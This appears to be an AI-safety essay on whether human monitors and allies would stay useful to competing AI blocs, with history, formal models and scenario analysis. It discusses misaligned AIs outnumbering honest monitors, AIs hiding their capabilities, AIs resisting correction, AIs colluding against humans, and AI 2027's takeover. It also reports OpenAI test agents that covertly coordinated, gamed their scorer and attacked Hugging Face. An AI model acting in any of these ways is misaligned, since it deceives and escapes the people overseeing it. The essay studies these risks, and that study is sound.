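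METR's record is some evidence against the charge that it is too friendly. In May, METR (2026) publicly concluded that part of an Anthropic risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a weak survey of staff. But Gyges is right about authority, because an evaluator's published complaint matters only if someone outside the company can act on it. Today, customers can leave and governments can sue. California sued OpenAI in November over what it called a loss of control of its AI systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A victorious coalition could ignore such a complaint.

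### Inspectors in Korea

The Korean armistice of July 1953 barred both sides from bringing in extra troops and weapons, and it created the Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission to check that they complied. The United Nations Command, which led the southern side, nominated Sweden and Switzerland as members, while North Korea and China nominated Poland and Czechoslovakia. All four counted as neutral because their combat forces hadn't fought in Korea, although Poland and Czechoslovakia had communist governments allied with the North.

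The commission sent inspection teams to five ports of entry on each side, but they worked there for less than three years. The UN Command complained that the North was smuggling in weapons and that the Polish and Czechoslovak members obstructed investigations. South Korea's government accused those members of spying. In June 1956, the UN Command suspended inspections in the South, and the teams on both sides withdrew to the demilitarized zone. A year later, the UN Command announced that it would no longer observe the limits on new weapons, and American nuclear weapons arrived in South Korea in 1958.

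The commission stayed at Panmunjom, on the border, with much less to do. When Czechoslovakia split in 1993, North Korea refused to accept the Czech Republic as its successor and expelled the delegation. In 1995, it expelled the Polish delegation too. Both countries had abandoned communism, so they were no longer friendly with North Korea. North Korea was also withdrawing from the armistice's other institutions because it wanted a peace treaty with the United States. Swiss and Swedish officers still work on the southern side.

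These inspectors lost their posts even though neither side had won the war. North Korea still faced the same enemy, so the rivalry alone wasn't enough to keep them employed. They needed the permission of governments that could withdraw it at any time, and North Korea had apparently valued its two nominees more as allies than as neutral observers. The armistice has held well enough to prevent another full-scale war, but the armies on both sides probably deserve more credit for that than the commission does.

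Human inspectors could lose their jobs during a truce between AI blocs. A bloc that caught its rival cheating might expel the inspectors and start building weapons again, and one that planned to cheat might expel them before doing so.

### Monitors and the systems they watch

Human inspection of a bloc's own AI systems would stay useful for longer than human verification of agreements between blocs. During a contest, a bloc has to worry that its rival has planted faults in the bloc's software or won over some of its AIs. Victory removes the rival, but software still fails, and some AIs might still put their own goals above the bloc's.

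Mohseni models a version of this problem in which AIs multiply in proportion to the resources they keep. Aligned AIs leave humans a share x_a of their resources, and misaligned AIs leave them nothing. Monitors catch a misaligned AI with probability q and take away a fraction σ (sigma) of its resources. On average, an aligned AI keeps 1 − x_a and a misaligned one keeps 1 − σq. Misaligned AIs therefore spread if

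σq < x_a

Suppose aligned AIs leave humans 10% of their resources, while monitors catch half of the misaligned AIs and take half of what those AIs have. Misaligned AIs then lose an average of 25% (0.5 × 0.5) and keep 75%, while aligned AIs keep 90%, so the misaligned AIs die out.

The result can change if the monitors are themselves members of the AI population, because misaligned monitors don't report other misaligned AIs. If z is the misaligned share of the population and q₀ is the detection rate when every monitor is honest, the actual rate is q₀(1 − z). Misaligned AIs then take over once their share passes

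z = 1 − x_a / (σq₀)

With the same numbers, this tipping point is 1 − 0.1/0.25 = 0.6. Misaligned AIs die out if they make up less than 60 percent of the population and take over if they make up more. More generous AIs are easier to displace, and if they left humans 0.2 instead of 0.1, the tipping point would fall to 20 percent. If outside monitors always caught half of the misaligned AIs, there would be no tipping point, and misaligned AIs would die out even if they started at 90 percent.

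For this reason, Mohseni recommends drawing monitors from outside the AI population that they monitor. People meet that condition, but only those who want AIs to stay aligned with humans, such as a human-led bloc or an AI that cares about people, would have this reason to employ them. A coalition that leaves humans nothing would not, because it has no such alignment to protect.

The winning coalition might still want its members to be loyal to one another. If loyal AIs gave up a tenth of their resources for shared projects and disloyal ones kept everything, the disloyal ones would be able to multiply faster, and the coalition would benefit from outside monitors. But instead of humans, it could use AIs with a different design that couldn't gain from helping the ones they watched. It could also decide centrally which AIs to copy, so that those with more resources wouldn't automatically multiply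 faster.

### Whether people could still judge

Human monitors are useful only if they notice when something is wrong. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three outside researchers investigated, spending a total of six days at OpenAI. According to Mother Jones, they had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, although they considered the agents' judgment significantly worse than human researchers'. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that these agents' answers were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

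In the summer of 2026, human judgment was still better than the available AI substitute, but there wasn't enough of it. AI systems will probably get better at inspecting and correcting other AI systems, while people won't read any faster than they do now.

More time might not solve the problem. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, says it is very hard to make sure that test results reveal much about how a model behaves outside the test. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, thinks evaluations are getting less accurate as systems become more complex, especially when several AIs act together.

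An inspector doesn't always have to be as capable as the system under inspection, because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. A bank examiner can spot missing money without being able to run the bank. But a computer program can often do simple checks more cheaply than a person, and people may be unable to judge a system's work at all when no simple check exists. People would keep an advantage on questions about what people want, and AI companies already buy data on human preferences. However, a coalition that didn't care about people would have little reason to ask them.

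People might still be worth having as monitors because they make different mistakes from AIs. Suppose ten copies of one AI check a system for planted faults and all miss the same 10 percent. Adding a person who misses 60 percent, for unrelated reasons, would reduce the share that everyone misses to 0.1 × 0.6, or 6 percent. Zhu and Cai similarly argue that AI critics aren't independent verifiers if they share the training data and misleading context of the AI they are checking.

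This is probably the strongest argument for human inspectors in a coalition that doesn't need human approval. But a second, separately built AI of equal accuracy would reduce the share of missed faults to 1 percent. A coalition would hire people only if it couldn't build such an AI or didn't trust it.

An AI could also hide its abilities. Mohseni considers humans who would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable. If such AIs aren't too common and the drawbacks of hiding are small enough, they all pretend to be weaker, including the aligned ones that want to continue their work. For example, if an AI values continuing at 10 and inspectors catch 30 percent of those that hide, hiding has an expected benefit of 7, so the AI hides if the drawbacks amount to less than that. Inspectors learn that the AIs they catch are capable, but the other 70 percent pass as weak, and inspection doesn't reveal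 which AIs are misaligned. Mohseni therefore advises against deciding whether to halt an AI based only on its capability.

Detection might also get worse as AIs improve. In one simulation, Mohseni assumes that if every AI were an honest monitor, they would catch about 45 percent of misaligned AIs when capability, κ, is 10, but only 8 percent when κ is 100. If each AI caught lost half its resources, the expected penalty would fall from about 0.22 to 0.04. For aligned AIs that leave humans 0.1, that penalty would be too small to protect them. The rate of decline is an assumption, and better inspection tools could slow it.

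### Correction that the AI doesn't want

Companies regularly retrain and shut down AI systems. The leaders of a human-led bloc would want to keep the power to force such changes during the contest, when a disobedient AI could lose them the war, and after winning, when it could overthrow them. But they would need only a small staff for this and would choose people loyal to themselves, so the public would benefit only if the leaders answered to the public.

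An autonomous bloc might accept correction for a while in exchange for human help. In the earlier Tullock example, human help raised a bloc's chance of winning from 50 to 52.4 percent. Suppose the helpers demanded a switch that would let them change the bloc's goals after it won, and that using it would make the victory worthless by the bloc's current goals. The bloc would gain from the deal only if the chance of the helpers using the switch was below about 4.5 percent. With no rival left, it wouldn't accept any chance of this. It would also have every reason to disable the switch once it no longer needed the helpers.

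Mohseni's model shows how much care an AI would need to accept correction permanently. In this part of the model, people value control over the AI as well as consumption, and no increase in consumption would make up for losing all control. Let c be the weight they give to control, ρ (rho) the probability that they correct an AI they fully control, and g the value, from 0 to 1, of what the AI would otherwise achieve. Full human control costs the AI ρ × g of its own goals and gives people a benefit of c. Weighing these by its care for people, α, as before, the AI accepts full control only if

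α ≥ ρg / (ρg + c)

Better oversight is harder for an AI to accept. If c = 0.5 and g = 1, an AI that people would correct 10 percent of the time needs care of at least 0.17 to accept oversight. If better inspections raised the correction rate to 90 percent, it would need at least 0.64. This calculation assumes that the AI has nearly all the bargaining power. Unlike the care needed to leave people resources, the care needed to accept oversight doesn't keep rising with the AI's capability.

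An AI that does not care about humans would resist any human correction that had a chance of working. A victorious coalition of such AIs would see human correction as a hindrance and end it. The coalition might keep human engineers to repair faults, but this would be internal checking, because the coalition would decide what counted as a fault.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom Mohseni cites, argues that a machine that aims to satisfy human preferences, but is unsure what they are, will defer to people because their objections give it information about those preferences. This could work even for a very capable AI with no rivals, but developers would have to build in that aim before either side won.

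People who could still shut down a victorious AI coalition would keep some leverage over it, even if it didn't care about them, because they could damage it. Mohseni recommends preserving this power, but it would work only while the coalition believed people could and would use it.

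## Whether AI blocs would choose humans or each other as allies

A bloc could make a deal with its rival instead of seeking human help against it. If AI blocs find each other easier to bargain with than people, human services may never be worth much, even during the contest. But the winners might not stay united, and some might want human allies against the others.

### The tribe and the two colonizers

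Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI safety, argues in *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* that people couldn't control several superintelligent AIs by playing them off against each other. Oligarchs who hate and fear each other often exploit the same population together. Ruthenis thinks this is because powerful parties talk to each other faster and more often than to the weak. Each extra round of talks gives the powerful a chance to protect their own interests when the weak aren't there to do the same.

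Ruthenis illustrates this with the story of a tribe that offers to guide colonizers to its resources. The two industrial nations that want its land are old enemies who hate each other much more than they hate the tribe. A clever member of the tribe also offers to help one nation lead the other into a trap, in return for protection and prosperity. The offer is good, and the nation seriously considers it.

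But before its next meeting with the tribe, that nation meets its enemy several times to argue about how to divide the land and perhaps about a trade treaty. At one meeting, its diplomats gain an advantage by hinting that the tribe dislikes the enemy. The enemy becomes more suspicious, so the trap is less likely to work and the tribe's offer is worth less. After a few more hints, everyone knows about the plan. The enemy then makes a counteroffer that the tribe can't match, and the two nations exploit the tribe together.

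The tribe loses partly because it misses most of the meetings. It also has nothing to offer on trade, which the two nations may care about more than its land. Both problems could be worse for people dealing with AIs. If two AIs exchanged one proposal a second and met human negotiators once a day, they would exchange 86,400 proposals between meetings. People could avoid slow negotiations by publishing a standing offer, such as a reward for any AI that reports a plot, but the other AIs would then know exactly what offer they had to beat.

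Ruthenis also suggests that superintelligent AIs could conspire without communicating. Good reasoners tend to reach the same conclusions, so each AI might predict what the others would do by working out what it would do itself. Two criminals who know each other well might similarly invent the same alibi when police question them separately. A third criminal who doesn't know them would tell a different story, even if nobody meant to exclude him.

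AIs might also read each other's code to check that a partner will keep its promises, and then they wouldn't need neutral human inspectors. People couldn't join such an agreement unless they could specify their own values precisely and recognize them in an AI's code. Nobody knows whether AIs will be able to do these things, but Ruthenis doesn't think the argument depends on them.

One reader replies that engineers needn't give AIs a chance to conspire. An AI could handle one brief request at a time, such as checking the next five minutes of a patient's treatment, and then forget it. It wouldn't know who sent the request or whether anyone was watching. This might work for AIs that people still control, but an autonomous bloc would have no reason to limit its own systems this way.

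### What the colonized gained from rivalry

Another objection is that Ruthenis gets the history wrong. European powers fought each other for colonies, and local peoples took sides. A reader argues that the choice of ally seems to have mattered, since the Cherokee fared much better than the Pequot or the Susquehannock. Ruthenis asks how often the colonized ended up better off by playing both sides, and the reader doesn't claim they generally did.

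Historical cases support both views. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, rival European governments agreed on rules for claiming African territory, and no African state took part. But Ethiopia benefited from the same rivalries. Emperor Menelik II obtained rifles from both Italy and France, and in 1896 his army defeated an Italian invasion at Adwa.

Ten years later, Britain, France and Italy agreed on their respective interests in Ethiopia without including Menelik in the negotiations. Ethiopia stayed independent until Italy invaded again in 1935. Britain and France did little to stop the invasion, largely because they wanted Italy's help against Germany. In 1941, after Italy had entered the Second World War on Germany's side, British and Ethiopian forces drove the Italians out.

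Ethiopia did well when it could defeat one of the rivals itself, and again when Britain had its own reasons to fight Italy. In between, its protests to the League of Nations achieved little. People dealing with AI blocs could be in a similar position, as long as they had a force that could defeat one of the blocs, as Menelik's army defeated Italy.

### AIs that partly care about people

Ruthenis assumes that none of the AIs care about people. A reader replies that some probably will, at least partly, and that this would determine which AIs ally with each other. Partly aligned AIs could form a coalition around their shared concern for humanity, while AIs with unrelated selfish goals have little in common. The selfish AIs might still unite against that coalition, much as Germany and Japan fought on the same side in the Second World War, though the reader thinks those two would almost certainly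 have fought each other if they had won.

Ruthenis accepts that this is a stronger argument than the one the essay was written to refute. People could benefit from such a coalition without selling anything or even being consulted. Suppose two AIs each give human welfare a weight of 30 percent and a private goal 70 percent. A joint successor that weighted their values equally would give 35 percent to each private goal and 30 percent to human welfare.

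An AI that cares somewhat about people might still leave them worse off than before AI. In Mohseni's model, a self-sufficient AI with a capability of 10 needed a care level of at least 0.76 to avoid this. If an AI that gave human welfare a weight of 30 percent merged equally with one that gave it none, the weight would also fall to 15 percent.

### A treaty between two AIs

The scenario *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, has two endings, and rival AIs make a deal in both. In the darker one, an American company and its Chinese competitor each build a superintelligent AI that secretly pursues its own goals. The two countries prepare for war until the AIs negotiate a peace treaty for them. Both governments agree to replace their AI systems with a new one, Consensus-1, which is supposed to enforce the peace but serves the goals of the two AIs that designed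 it. Once it has enough robots and factories, it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

Neither AI tries to win human allies away from the other. They don't need to, because both governments already trust them and give them what they want.

In the other ending, the American company builds an AI that is loyal to it. The Chinese AI still has its own goals and betrays the Chinese government in return for resources in space. The deal leaves out only the people whose AI was disloyal, which fits the reader's reply to Ruthenis.

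Both endings of AI 2027 are fiction, and the AIs in them make deals because its writers thought they would. MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), from a nonprofit that warns about superintelligence, calls the scenario unrealistically smooth. It treats loss of control at the end of 2027 as the most likely single story, but puts the median date around 2030 or 2031. More time would give people more chances to make their own offers.

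### Whether people could make a better offer

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argued in an essay that people could defend themselves better than the AI 2027 scenario assumes. In July 2025, a discussion of the essay under *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025) turned to whether AIs would side with people or with each other. The main participants were Tom Davidson and Lukas Finnveden, who wrote *AI-Enabled Coups* with a third author.

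Davidson asks why AIs would conspire with each other rather than with some group of people. A single AI could report all the others, and people could openly offer it a reward, backed by legal institutions they intended to uphold. AIs that planned to seize power would be breaking the law and lying, so they would have reason to doubt each other's promises. Revolutionaries often turn on each other for similar reasons.

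Finnveden wants people to try such deals but doubts that they would reliably prevent a takeover. He thinks it less than 50 percent likely that people would credibly offer AIs a large share of all future resources, even if that would prevent one. People might also be unable to judge which AI was telling the truth when several accused each other. And he expects the AIs to arrange for each of them to keep some bargaining power after the takeover, rather than rely on promises alone.

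Davidson replies that a few people could make the offer without everyone else's agreement. Some evidence would also be easy to understand, such as an AI's attempt to copy itself out of its developer's control. AIs might avoid leaving such evidence by choosing only plots too complicated for people to follow, but that would limit what they could do.

People might not have to offer an AI much if each extra resource mattered less to it than the last. Suppose a takeover has a 15 percent chance of success and would give an AI a third of all resources, while people offer it 1 percent for certain. An AI that values resources in proportion to their amount expects 5 percent from the takeover, so it joins the plot. But suppose the value of resources to an AI rises only with their square root, so that four times the resources are worth only twice as much to it. The human offer is then worth √0.01 = 0.1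 and the takeover 0.15 × √0.333, or about 0.087, so this AI accepts the offer and reports the other AIs.

Finnveden agrees that such an AI would be easier to satisfy, but he worries about AIs that are harder to satisfy. He also doubts that a few individuals could give an AI legal rights that a later government wouldn't take away, though a large amount of Bitcoin might satisfy an AI with modest wants. Davidson accepts that superintelligent AIs would eventually become competent enough to make useful deals, while people might not.

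A commenter called GideonF suggests a bolder bargain, in which an AI that could expect a third of all future resources from a settlement with two rivals might prefer to defeat them with human help and keep, say, 80 percent. If the fighting destroyed nothing and losing left it with nothing, the AI would gain from this deal whenever its chance of winning was above about 42 percent, because 0.42 × 0.8 is about a third. Ruthenis answers that people couldn't enforce the deal or verify that the AI meant to honor it, and that if they asked the AI for tools to check its honesty, it would give them ones that didn't work.

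Ruthenis's objection is stronger against GideonF's deal than against Davidson's. In GideonF's deal, the AI wins first and must then leave people their 20 percent. In Davidson's, people stay in charge and owe the AI a reward, so the AI has to trust them. If people can understand the evidence, they can check what the AI tells them about the other AIs before they reward it.

Davidson's kind of deal therefore has to come early, while people still control the courts and the computers. Once AI blocs controlled territory and armies, people would have to accept an AI's promise about what it would do after winning, as in GideonF's deal. Some AI would also have to be willing to take the offer. Another commenter, Abram Demski, points out that even thousands of AI companies would train their systems with similar methods and data, so the systems might all go wrong in similar ways.

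### Cooperation among agents at OpenAI

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face provides some evidence of how AI agents cooperate. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from each other, but roughly 1,200 of them found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. Many had tasks that OpenAI didn't realize were impossible, and they wanted to trick the scoring software. About 700 joined the attack, mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

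One agent sent hundreds of assignments to others, who often passed parts of the work on. Some agents looked for others that were running out of time on their own tasks and pressed them to try experiments that could make them fail. Several agreed, giving up their own chances to get information for the group. Cooperation sometimes broke down into conflict. METR found that the agents recognized the attack was unethical but joined because they thought it would be useful and were generally inclined to help their "peers."

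These events support Finnveden's view that AIs would probably find some way to communicate. They also show that developers can fail to keep AIs apart even when they try. But the agents weren't rivals. They were all trying to trick the same scorer, and one agent's success didn't hurt the others. Many were copies of the same model, so they may also have been unusually willing to trust each other.

A better test of Ruthenis's argument would give agents opposing goals and something to divide, and let people make one of them a tempting offer. Researchers could run small versions with today's systems, though it would be hard to know whether far more capable AIs would behave the same way.

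### Whom the winners would keep

If the blocs settle with each other, or one wins with the help of other AIs, the resulting coalition may still have internal rivalries. *The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) describes how human dictators have to worry about palace coups and the collapse of their own coalitions, as well as mass protests and revolutions. Many give jobs that need competent people to loyal supporters instead. A ruler with no outside enemy may therefore still want allies, and may prefer weak ones who can't replace him.

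*Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2008) examines which allies would stay in a ruling coalition. In the simplest version of its model, each member has a fixed amount of power, and any group with more than half of a coalition's power can expel the rest permanently. Members want the largest possible share of power and can't make binding promises. The coalition need not shrink to one ruler, because members can see that if they help to expel someone, they may be next. A coalition therefore lasts if no group inside it is both strong enough to take over and able to last on its own.

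One ruler alone is stable, but two members with unequal power aren't, because the stronger one expels the weaker. Three members with unequal power can last if the strongest has less power than the other two combined. Any two of them could expel the third, but the stronger of those two could then expel the weaker, so the weaker one refuses to take part.

The paper is about human politics, but the rule can also be applied to a coalition of three imaginary AIs with powers of 3, 4 and 5. None has more than half of the total power of 12. If the AIs with 4 and 5 expelled the third, the one with 5 would then expel the one with 4. The weaker member of any other pair would also be expelled, so all three stay.

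Now suppose humans also belong to the coalition, with a power of 0.1. The three AIs have almost all the power and can last without the humans, so they drop them. The AIs with powers of 3 and 4 wouldn't want to expel the strongest AI and keep the humans instead, because the AI with 4 would then have more than half of the group's total power of 7.1 and could expel everyone else.

If humans instead have a power of 1.5, they and the AIs with 3 and 4 hold 8.5 out of 13.5, which is enough to expel the strongest AI. The AI with 4 then has less than half of the group's power, so it can't take over alone, and the group lasts. Both AIs prefer this to ruling with the strongest AI because their shares of power grow, from 25 to 35 percent for the AI with 3 and from 33 to 47 percent for the AI with 4. Humans have the remaining 18 percent. They are useful because they are strong enough to restrain the AI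 with 4 but leave more power for the others than the strongest AI would.

The threshold in this example is 1, the difference between 3 and 4. If humans had less power than that, they and the AI with 3 couldn't restrain the AI with 4. Humans would need less if the two AIs were more evenly matched. With AI powers of 3.95, 4 and 5, 0.1 would be enough. But if two AIs were exactly equal, as in the earlier example with 45, 45 and 10 votes, they could safely drop the humans because neither could then outvote the other.

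### How long human allies would be needed

The threshold can rise after the coalition forms. If the two remaining AIs became ten times as powerful, at 30 and 40, while humans stayed at 1.5, humans would need more than 10 to help the weaker AI restrain the stronger one. Without that, the stronger AI would expel them both. The weaker AI therefore has a selfish reason to keep people strong, perhaps by giving them control of some power plants or weapons, but building up its own strength might be easier.

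In the comments on Buterin's essay, Kokotajlo argues that a country such as France might protect its power grid from an AI's hackers but would still have to defeat an army of robots and drones built by the world's two largest economies. A country that could survive an attack but couldn't affect who won a war would be of little use to an AI looking for allies against another AI.

Allies don't always notice in time that the balance of power is changing. In the Soviet Union in the 1920s, Grigory Zinoviev and Lev Kamenev joined Stalin against Leon Trotsky, whom many saw as Lenin's most likely successor. Stalin then joined Nikolai Bukharin against Zinoviev and Kamenev, and in 1929 he had Bukharin removed from the Politburo, the party's ruling committee. Each of these allies had helped defeat someone who might later have helped them against Stalin. AIs might be better at foreseeing such betrayals,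 which would make the weaker ones more careful about dropping human allies they still needed.

The model also assumes that nobody can make a binding promise. If AIs could bind themselves, for example by merging into a joint successor, the AIs with power 3 and 4 could do without the humans even if the humans had a power of 1.5. Together the two AIs have 7 out of 13.5, just over half, so they could expel both the humans and the strongest AI. They would then split power 43 percent to 57, which is better for both than sharing it with people. Divisions among the winners would therefore help humans only if the humans still had enough power to change which coalition won, and only while the AIs couldn't trust each other without them.
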